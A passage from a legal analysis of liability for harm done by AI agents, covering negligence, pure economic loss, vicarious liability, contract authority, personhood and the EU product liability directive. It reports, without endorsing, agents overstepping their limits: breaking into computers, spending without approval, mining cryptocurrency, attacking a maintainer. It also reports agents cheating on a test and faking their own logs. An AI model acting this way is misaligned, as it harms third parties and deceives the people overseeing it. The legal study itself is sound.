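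Some courts avoid such all-or-nothing results by compensating claimants for a lost chance. Each of the five owners would then receive 40% of 300,000 euros, or 120,000, and the total of 600,000 would equal the loss at two cold stores. But Herbosch notes that courts use this approach mainly in medical cases, and he expects victims of AI in other fields to struggle to get compensation. This is a significant exception to his view that ordinary tort law is adequate for harm caused by AI.

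English law has other ways around the problem. According to Whittaker, the final version of the panel's statement added that a court may sometimes ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords went further and accepted that materially increasing the risk was enough, because scientists could not show which employer's asbestos had made the claimants ill. A&O Shearman note that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so it would be little help to the cold stores at present.

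An expert can run the same agent a thousand times with and without a particular safeguard, which is impossible with a surgeon's operation. The panel mentions such simulations as a way of proving causation, and the UK AI Security Institute has replayed its own incident with changed instructions. But the claimant needs access to the model and the logs. If a defendant failed to keep proper records, an English court may interpret the remaining evidence in the claimant's favour. The EU's AI Act requires logging for some systems, and the EU once proposed shifting part of the burden of proof to defendants.

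California bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and senators later amended it to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

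The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The claimant must still prove duty, breach and causation, because the section does not make anyone liable. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. An operator cannot say "the agent did it, not us", but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen such an act, and it may use much the same facts to do so. The section makes the most difference when the harm was clearly foreseeable and the operator has few other arguments.

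An operator's carelessness does not necessarily free the developer from liability. Herbosch points out that American law sometimes holds people liable for enabling someone else's carelessness. The developer and the operator may then both be liable, and how they divide the damages is a separate issue.

### Money lost without physical damage

The ticket seller lost money but suffered no injury or physical damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts in many countries usually refuse to compensate it in negligence claims, however careless the defendant was.

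In *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972), the English Court of Appeal distinguished financial losses that result from physical damage from those that do not. Workmen digging up a road in Birmingham cut a power cable and left a steel factory without electricity for 14 hours. The factory had to empty its furnace, which reduced the value of the metal inside by £368 and cost the factory £400 in profit on that batch. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it could not make during the power cut. The court awarded the first two sums, because they resulted from damage to the metal, but not the third.

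Lord Denning, the senior judge, admitted that this was a choice of policy. He reasoned that power cuts are common and most people make up the lost work. He also thought that claims would be endless and hard to check, and that it was better for many people to bear small losses than for one contractor to bear them all. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented because he considered the £1,767 just as direct and foreseeable a result of the carelessness as the £400.

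California's Supreme Court applied the same rule to a much larger event. Starting in October 2015, an underground storage facility near Los Angeles leaked natural gas for four months. About 15,000 people moved out, and local businesses lost customers. The court unanimously rejected the businesses' claims. Justice Cuéllar saw no reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles from the leak but not one 5.1 miles away, or to exclude suppliers and employees who had also lost income. He added that businesses can insure their own limited losses more easily than a gas company can insure against everyone's.

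The court called the rule the "least-worst", as Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court caps gas company's liability for Aliso Canyon leak* (2019) reports, and said the legislature might be able to improve it. Courts elsewhere in the United States mostly agree with the rule. New Jersey is the main exception. It allows claims by an identifiable group that the defendant had reason to think its conduct would harm. The ticket seller would struggle to meet even that test, because an agent with access to the whole internet could have harmed almost any business.

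Claimants can also recover if they have a special relationship with the defendant. In California, this usually means the defendant mishandled a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the British panel's draft statement described a special relationship as one party voluntarily taking responsibility towards the other, generally through a contract. The user in the worked case has a contract with the operator, but the ticket seller has no such relationship with anyone in the chain.

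Continental European legal systems differ on whether people can claim for purely financial loss. The German Federal Court of Justice has held that building rules against damaging cables do not protect electricity customers who lose only money, whereas French law has no general bar on such claims.

The rule fits a break-in less well than a gas leak, because the ticket seller is the direct victim of an attack on its own system, and a court could compensate it without compensating everyone who trades with it. Cuéllar expressly left open whether the difficulty of drawing lines is the same in cyberspace. He pointed to *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue over a data breach at their employer although their losses were purely financial. But an employer holds its staff's data and knows who they are, so the case only modestly supports a stranger's claim.

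The rule matters most when harm is widespread. Of the 30 million euros lost after the faulty update, 28 million are purely economic losses. Companies can now foresee losses from break-ins most easily, but negligence law mostly leaves these uncompensated. Negligence law readily compensates physical damage, for which there are fewer precedents involving agents.

This also weakens the incentive to take precautions. If the operator expects to pay only for the 2 million euros of spoiled stock and injuries, a 2% risk costs it 40,000 euros a year. Even if it also had to repay the users' 8 million, the risk would cost it 200,000 euros a year, no more than the safeguards cost. An operator that cared only about its own costs would have no reason to buy the safeguards, although they would save society 600,000 euros a year.

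### The worked case

The operator is the most promising defendant in a negligence claim. It let the agent use the saved card without asking the user, and apparently did nothing to stop the agent from installing programs on strangers' computers. Both risks were foreseeable by late 2026, and limits on the agent's permissions would have been fairly cheap.

If the developer's tests showed that the update made break-ins more common, it would probably be innocent under the hacking statutes but could well be liable in negligence for releasing the update anyway. The same applies if it ran no such tests but a careful developer would have. It would have a better defence if the model behaved well in tests and the fault lay in the operator's tools or instructions.

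The user was probably not careless. Her instruction was vague, but if the operator advertised an agent that could work unattended, she could reasonably leave it running while she slept. The argument that she was careless would be stronger if she had switched off a spending limit or ignored a warning about earlier break-ins.

If the claimants prove carelessness and causation, the likely results are as follows.

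| Loss | Single case (euros) | After the update (euros) | Likely result in negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending from the user's card | 4,000 | 8 million | Purely economic; users must rely on their contracts and consumer law |
| Break-in at a ticket seller | 50,000 | 20 million | Purely economic; probably no compensation |
| Spoiled stock | 300,000 | 1.5 million | Compensation, with a reduction for the owner's own carelessness |
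| Worker's injury | 100,000 | 0.5 million | Full compensation |

In England, the cold store owner's failure to change the factory password can reduce its compensation but, according to Pinsent Masons, can never defeat the claim entirely. If a court held the owner one-third responsible, the owner would receive 200,000 euros instead of 300,000. The owner's carelessness would not reduce the injured worker's compensation, because the worker did not choose the password.

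## Answering for an agent as an employer answers for an employee

A negligence claim against an operator fails if the operator was careful. A co-author of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement told the Law Gazette that people had raised this gap during the consultation, since an agent may do harm even when it was reasonable to deploy it. In England and the United States, employers have to pay when an employee negligently injures someone at work, even if they chose, trained and supervised the employee well. This is vicarious liability, which American lawyers also call *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). Extending it to AI agents would close much of the gap, but at present it covers only wrongs committed by people.

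### How the rule works for employees

An employer is vicariously liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, controls how employees do it and can insure against their mistakes more easily than they can.

Whether someone counts as an employee depends largely on control. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that courts look at the contract and at how much control the hirer exercised, and that hiring an independent contractor does not make the hirer vicariously liable. A householder who hires a plumber decides which pipe to mend but not how to mend it, so she is not vicariously liable if the plumber floods the flat below.

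An employee can disobey orders and still act within the scope of the job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned the rival's bus. The company had expressly forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way.

An employer is not liable for harm an employee causes while on "a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. A van driver who makes a short detour to buy lunch is normally still at work, but one who drives to another city to see a friend is not. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor at the supermarket published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against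 it.

### Crimes committed to finish a task

Employers can be liable for their employees' crimes too. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a client into signing over her property, and the House of Lords held the firm liable although it had gained nothing from the fraud.

An agent that breaks into a computer because it cannot otherwise finish its task resembles the bus driver more than the auditor. American courts often consider whether the employee was trying, at least in part, to serve the employer. English courts consider how closely the wrong was connected with the work the employee was authorised to do. If a human assistant broke in for the same reason, the employer would have a fairly weak argument that the break-in was a frolic.

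The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test, which was their assigned task, but cheating defeated its purpose. The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency would be closer to a frolic if the mining had nothing to do with its task.

The comparison with employees is imperfect because an agent has no private life. Employers are not liable for what their staff do for their own purposes, which the law calls a frolic. An operator would be liable for everything its agent does if none of it counts as private, but would escape liability in most of the cases that matter if every departure from instructions counts as a frolic. A workable test would have to focus on the connection between the harmful act and the assigned task.

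### Who the employer would be

A company that runs an agent in its own business is clearly in the position of an employer, because it assigns the work, sets the permissions and keeps the profit. A consumer who subscribes to an agent is less clearly its employer, because she chooses the goal but the operator decides which tools the agent has and when it must ask for approval.

English courts faced a similar problem in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947). A harbour board hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The hirers could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, so the board was liable as his employer, even though the hire contract made him the hirers' employee. By the same reasoning, the operator of a consumer's agent would usually count as its employer.

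*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the European Commission appointed, draws a similar distinction for a separate rule on strict liability. It distinguishes the "frontend operator", who decides to use the technology and benefits from it, from the "backend operator", who continuously defines its features and supports it. Under the proposed rule, whichever of the two has more control over the risk would be liable. For an agent supplied by subscription, the backend operator could be the business that built the agent or, if a model update caused the fault, the model's developer.

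Agents that start other agents make it even harder to treat the user as the employer. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several others that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. American copyright law has its own form of vicarious liability, which requires the right and ability to supervise the copying. Mukherjee and Chang think the user would escape it because she had no such ability. They propose tracing responsibility through the whole chain of people and agents, using what an agent was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had as evidence of human fault.

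### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Vicarious liability makes one person responsible for a tort that another committed. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be held responsible. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a barrister's summary of the UK panel's statement, gives this as the reason English law cannot make anyone vicariously liable for the acts of an AI. Gabison and Xian add that a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) and an agent must both agree to their relationship, and that current AI agents cannot genuinely do so.

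English law has two partial ways around this, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An employer is vicariously liable if a human employee negligently misuses an AI. Some duties are also "non-delegable", so a person who hands the work to someone else remains responsible for it. For example, a hospital must treat its patients safely, so it is likely to be liable if its AI harms a patient, even if the hospital was not negligent. Neither helps a stranger whose computer an agent attacks while everyone at the operator is behaving sensibly.

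Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a more general answer. They accept that AI agents have no intentions in the human sense but argue that the law often does not require actual intentions. Courts can ascribe an intention, for instance by treating a person who knew that a result was practically certain as having intended it. They can also ignore intentions and compare a person's conduct with an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

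Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and the people who use it would be responsible as principals. In general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

They argue that the law takes account of what defendants actually thought mainly to protect human freedom. American libel law, for example, protects speakers who make honest mistakes about public figures, because the fear of being sued might otherwise keep people quiet. A program has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. This argument is persuasive about the program itself, but strict rules could still discourage a company from offering useful agents.

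The proposal is less clear about whose conduct a court should judge. When Ayres and Balkin discuss a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of crimes, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and consider whether the designers took reasonable care. This is the ordinary negligence test, under which a careful company would not be liable. Under true vicarious liability, the court would judge the agent's own act by asking whether a reasonable human assistant with the same task would have done it. A reasonable assistant would not break into a ticket seller's system, so the operator would be liable however carefully it had built the agent. This stricter version better fits their principle about replacing humans, but it would probably require legislation.

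The Expert Group recommended something close to it, that a business using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should have liability matching its vicarious liability for those helpers. Courts would judge the technology by the standard for humans until it outperformed them, and then compare it with similar technology that the business could be expected to use. Victims would still fare differently from country to country, because the rules for human helpers vary. In Germany, for example, an employer can generally avoid liability in tort by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

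### The framework in *Acting with AI*

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that existing doctrines can deal with agents if courts first identify how the person and the AI were working together. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act jointly. Yao claims only that an AI seems to share plans with its user, not that it does so in Bratman's full sense, and that users therefore trust it and check less. The table sets out the three kinds of interaction, one of which has two forms.

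| Interaction | Example | Doctrine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person controls each step | Using a text editor | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker is liable if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning: the AI chooses how to reach a person's goal | Booking a flight | The control test for independent contractors | The user is usually not liable for the AI's methods; the developer or operator may be |
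| Joint planning: a person carries out the AI's advice | Relying on AI legal research | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | It depends on whether the person could see how uncertain the advice was |
| Autonomous drift: the AI pursues an aim nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer is liable and the user is not |

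A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would use the interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, tool use and approvals, to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party, without confirmation? A step that served the user's goal counts as joint planning even if it was unauthorised, while a step with no connection to that goal counts as drift.

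Yao applies the framework to four incidents. In one, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay for the sponsorship, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. The companies behind the agent may therefore be liable if they let it make such commitments without a spending cap or confirmation, but the user would share the blame if he had knowingly let it make payments without restriction.

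In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If the program had presented them as real decisions it had found, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it had clearly warned that the citations were unverified, the lawyers would be mostly responsible. A third case, based on allegations in lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, involves a companion chatbot that gradually began encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself. Yao classifies this as drift, so the developer alone would be liable.

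In the fourth case, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator had allowed it to write a blog but had reportedly not read the post. The interaction began as joint planning and moved towards drift when the agent wrote the attack. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom it had knowingly given the agent and whether it had ignored warning signs.

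Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard from these cases. Agents would have to ask before high-risk actions, show how certain they are and where their information comes from, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If logs were missing, a court could assume they would have counted against the company that controlled them, or shift the burden of proof to that company. A user who knowingly switched on an autonomous mode would bear more of the blame, but the developer would still be responsible for a design that let the agent do serious harm without checking.

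The framework helps decide when a user should not have to pay, but it is weaker at explaining why the developer should. When a contractor or an employee on a frolic causes harm, the hirer is not vicariously liable, but the victim can still sue the contractor or employee. An AI agent cannot be sued, so Yao has to go beyond the employment doctrines and hold the developer responsible through product liability or a duty to constrain the agent.

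The reliance on logs is also risky. Some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own records, and under Yao's test a plausible but false explanation in a log could make drift count as joint planning. Yao recognises that the company most likely to be sued often controls the logs. Yao also accepts that users may approve requests out of habit, that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that some liable companies will be unable to pay. Another weakness is that the classification depends on what the user authorised, even though a stranger whose system the agent broke into suffers the same loss either way.

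### Purchases and promises

A human agent can bind a principal to a contract in three main ways. The principal may have given the agent permission (actual authority), may have led the other party to believe that the agent had permission (apparent authority), or may accept the deal afterwards (ratification). A user who discovers that her AI agent has bought concert tickets and then tries to resell them has probably ratified the purchase.

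American legislators made automated contracts possible long before today's AI agents. Under Connecticut's statute, which Ayres and Balkin quote, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The statute follows a model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Forty-nine states have adopted the model law, according to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026); New York has its own statute. The model law lets an individual undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but that rule does not cover bad choices by her own agent.

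These statutes prevent a user from arguing that there is no contract merely because a machine made it, but they do not settle how far the agent's authority extends. In the Davos case, permission to arrange meetings did not obviously include permission to spend $31,000, but the sponsor could argue that the man had let the agent negotiate in his name. Consumer law may give a buyer further ways to cancel an unwanted purchase.

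In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a trading program that sold coins at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that nobody could have believed the price was genuine. The court examined what the programmer had known when writing the program, found no improper knowledge, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel. Examining the programmer's knowledge worked because the program always responded to the same inputs in the same way. It would be much less helpful for an agent that devises its own strategy long after its developer has finished training it.

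A company can also be responsible for false information from its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline correctly stated on another page of its website that they could not apply after travelling, and it refused a refund.

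Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

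In *Moffatt*, a small-claims tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision is narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that companies are responsible for their AI agents. The tribunal did not treat the chatbot as an employee or a contracting agent. Moffatt was also a customer who had relied on what the airline told him, whereas the victims of a break-in usually have no dealings with the company.

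### Making the agent a legal person

If AI agents were legal persons, they could commit torts, and courts could hold their operators vicariously liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving robots the status of "electronic persons". The Expert Group rejected the idea two years later as unnecessary, because existing people and companies can and should answer for the harm. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting AI personhood.

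*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal personhood. Legislators create companies and other "fictional" persons to organise relations between people, but they recognise human beings as persons because of what humans are. The paper argues that classing some advanced future systems as mere objects could make the law incoherent, for instance if people wanted to marry their robots or leave them an inheritance. This is a reason to consider the status of future AI, but it does little to show that personhood would help today's victims.

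The most common objection is that an agent has nothing to pay with. When the Expert Group reported, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, Out-Law, quoted a lawyer named Cameron asking where the assets or funding for civil liability would come from. The objection is weaker if the operator is vicariously liable, since employees often cannot pay large damages either and victims sue the employer instead. It is much stronger if only the agent is liable, like a company whose shareholders risk only what they invested. An operator could then give each agent 10,000 euros and refuse to pay more. In the worked case, the victims would receive about two cents for every euro they lost.

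Roman law had a similar arrangement for slaves, who were not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* describes how a master could let a slave trade with a fund called the *peculium*. Creditors could claim from the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the slave had acted on the master's orders. Such a cap may be tolerable for traders who can find out about it before they deal with an agent, but someone whose computer is hacked by the agent does not choose to deal with it.

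Shruti Rajagopalan raises a different objection in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted as legal persons through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without any identifiable human in that role, and making it a legal person would not provide one.

Personhood also seems unnecessary for making operators answer for their agents. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an agent's conduct to people achieves the practical aims of personhood without giving AI a new moral status. A legislature could provide that an agent's acts count as those of its operator's employee.

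### The worked case

Under current English law, and probably in most American courts, nobody is vicariously liable for any of the 454,000 euros, because no person committed the break-ins. The cold store's owner has a non-delegable duty to provide its staff with a safe system of work. But the owner had not chosen to use the mining agent, so the injured worker would have a stronger claim based on the owner's failure to change the factory password.

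Suppose instead that a legislature had made operators liable for agents as employers are for employees. The operator would be the employer, because the user set only the goal. Both break-ins would probably fall within the scope of the agent's work, because both served the instruction to earn money. The agent attacked the ticket seller to resell tickets, and it mined cryptocurrency to recover what it had spent. Yao's test would lead to a similar result, since the log would connect each step to the user's goal.

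The ticket seller would still have a problem if the court treated the break-in as carelessness, because negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss. But a human hacker would have acted deliberately, and courts in several American states treat deliberate, harmful interference with a computer as a form of trespass. If the court attributed an intention to the agent, as Ayres and Balkin propose, the seller would have a much better claim. Attributing intention could also help the cold store's owner in England, where a victim's own carelessness does not reduce the damages for an intentional trespass to goods.

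| Loss | Single case (euros) | After the update (euros) | Likely result if the agent counted as the operator's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending from the user's card | 4,000 | 8 million | The operator pays, unless the user had authorised or ratified the purchases |
| Break-in at a ticket seller | 50,000 | 20 million | The operator pays if the court treats the break-in as deliberate; otherwise probably nothing |
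| Spoiled stock | 300,000 | 1.5 million | The operator pays, perhaps without a reduction for the unchanged password |
| Worker's injury | 100,000 | 0.5 million | The operator pays in full |

If all these claims succeeded, the operator would be liable for the full 30 million euros after the faulty update. At a 2% yearly risk, that liability would justify the cost of the safeguards that negligence law gives the operator no financial reason to buy.

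## Liability without fault for defective products and dangerous activities

Treating operators like employers would probably require legislation, but product liability already exists. A manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A second kind of strict liability covers unusually dangerous activities and does not require a defect, but courts apply it to very few.

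On 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will replace a 1985 directive on defective products. Member states must transpose it into national law without making the rules stricter or more lenient, except where the directive allows it. Judges can also interpret the rules using the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede them. An earlier printing of the same law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), contains the recitals in full.

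### Software as a product

Lawyers disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software sold without a physical object. The new definition of a product expressly includes software. According to the recitals, software covers AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. An AI agent sold by subscription is therefore a product even though its user never receives a copy.

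Information is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a difficult case, because the program is a product but a court might treat its answer as information. An agent that breaks into a computer is easier to classify, because the program itself does the damage.

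The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model is therefore not liable for it, but a company that builds a paid agent on that model is liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

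A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it and sells it under their own name, or develops it for their own use. The operator in the worked case is therefore the agent's manufacturer, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component, the AI model. The victim can sue either for the whole loss. The operator is liable for a defective model it built into its agent, even if it could not have found the defect. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or from the operator's instructions to the developer.

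A company that buys a finished agent and runs it in its own business is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent. A consumer who uses one at home is not a manufacturer either. If a shop gives a well-made agent an unsuitable job and someone is hurt, the victim has to rely on negligence.

Many AI companies are based outside the EU. In those cases, victims can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the victim cannot identify any responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one within a month. The same applies to an online platform, such as an app store, but only if an average consumer would think the platform was supplying the product. A foreign company that sells subscriptions through its own website may have no such partner in the EU, so a victim might have to enforce a judgment abroad.

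### How a court judges a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and any individual who suffers damage can claim, including a bystander. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. The manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. An operator that relied on a tired user to notice a dangerous request would therefore have a weak defence.

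Under the European Union's product liability directive, courts must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety, among other circumstances. According to the directive's recitals, which do not bind courts, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". That position is much less favourable to companies than negligence law, in which they can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

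Updates extend the period for which a manufacturer is responsible. Under the old rules, courts judged a product by what people could expect when it went on sale. Under the new rules, a manufacturer that can still send updates remains in control of the product, and courts consider what people could expect when that control ended. A later, safer version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

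A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could help victims of a faulty update, since all 2,000 agents in the worked case received the same update. The operator might reply that the agents had different instructions and that most of them never broke into anything.

How safe an agent has to be is less clear if it causes harm only rarely. In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify it. The judge held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. On that approach, an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer would be defective even if only one in a million did so. Later English judges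 have been more willing to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. Courts have not yet applied the new directive to an agent.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Companies hold most of the evidence, so a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. The company may even have to compile material for the case and present it in a form the claimant can understand. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, Belgium's government accepts that this goes further than existing Belgian law. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The disclosure rules apply only to the parties, so a claimant who needs logs from an outside cloud company has to rely on national procedure.

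The directive also contains five presumptions. The defendant can rebut any of them.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The defect | The operator withholds the agent's logs |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect | The agent kept no logs although the law required them |
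| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The defect | An agent told to earn money disables a cooling system |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | An agent known to overload computers stops one that controls machinery |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The claimant would have to explain why the model chose to break in |

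The last presumption is the most useful for AI because the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. It probably makes the most difference in countries that normally require a high degree of certainty. In Ireland, where a civil claimant already needs to show only that something is more likely than not, it may change little. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed making the conditions for this presumption easier to meet, which may conflict with the ban on departing from the directive.

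Strict liability also makes causation easier to prove in the example of the five cold stores. In negligence, each victim had to show that proper testing would probably have prevented that particular break-in. Under the directive, an injured worker has to show that a defective agent caused the injury. If a tendency to break into computers is itself a defect, all five workers could win their claims, even if the most careful company would have prevented only two of the accidents.

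The victim must still find out whose agent it was. The three-year time limit starts only when the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

### The manufacturer's defences

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The European Union's new directive keeps this defence, but not for defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or by a failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. The operator in the worked case therefore could not use this defence by arguing that its agent had been safe until the update.

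A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. In the blood case, the judge held that a similar defence was not available once the general risk was known, even though nobody could identify the infected bags. An operator that knows agents sometimes break into computers probably could not use the defence for the same reason, even if it could not tell which agent would do so next. Member states can abolish this defence in some circumstances. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it, except for genetically engineered products.

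Someone else's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The worker can still claim the full amount from the operator even though the cold store's owner left the factory password unchanged. A court may reduce the award only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom the injured person is responsible. Neither contract terms nor national law can exclude or cap the liability.

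### Where and when the directive applies

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that manufacturers put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left out that day, and the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected it. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update can bring one under the new law.

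If no more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. An update that makes an agent much more persistent might meet both conditions. A company that released its agent in October 2026 could therefore bring it under the new directive by releasing such an update in January 2027.

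In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had transposed the directive. Another twelve member states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany was one of the twelve with draft laws, and its parliament scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that parliament passed the law, which is the first full revision of German product liability since 1989 and applies from 9 December.

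Victims in a country that misses the deadline are in a weaker position, because they generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Victims may also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

### The worked case under the directive

If the operator released its agent in a member state that had transposed the directive, and a court finds the agent defective, the results are as follows.

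| Loss | Single case (euros) | After the update (euros) | Result under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending from the user's card | 4,000 | 8 million | Not covered: purely economic loss |
| Break-in at a ticket seller | 50,000 | 20 million | Not covered: the claimant is a company and its loss is purely economic |
| Spoiled stock | 300,000 | 1.5 million | Not covered: property used only for business |
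| Worker's injury | 100,000 | 0.5 million | Covered in full |

The directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes, and data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. It therefore covers 22% of the losses in the single case and less than 2% after the update.

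Small changes to the facts could change the result. If the cold store also held a family's frozen food, the family could claim for it. If the agent had deleted the user's holiday photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she had a free backup. If it had destroyed the only key to her private cryptocurrency, she might recover the value of the coins, because the directive covers all financial losses that result from destroyed data. But she cannot recover the 4,000 euros as property damage, because the agent spent the money and did not damage or destroy it.

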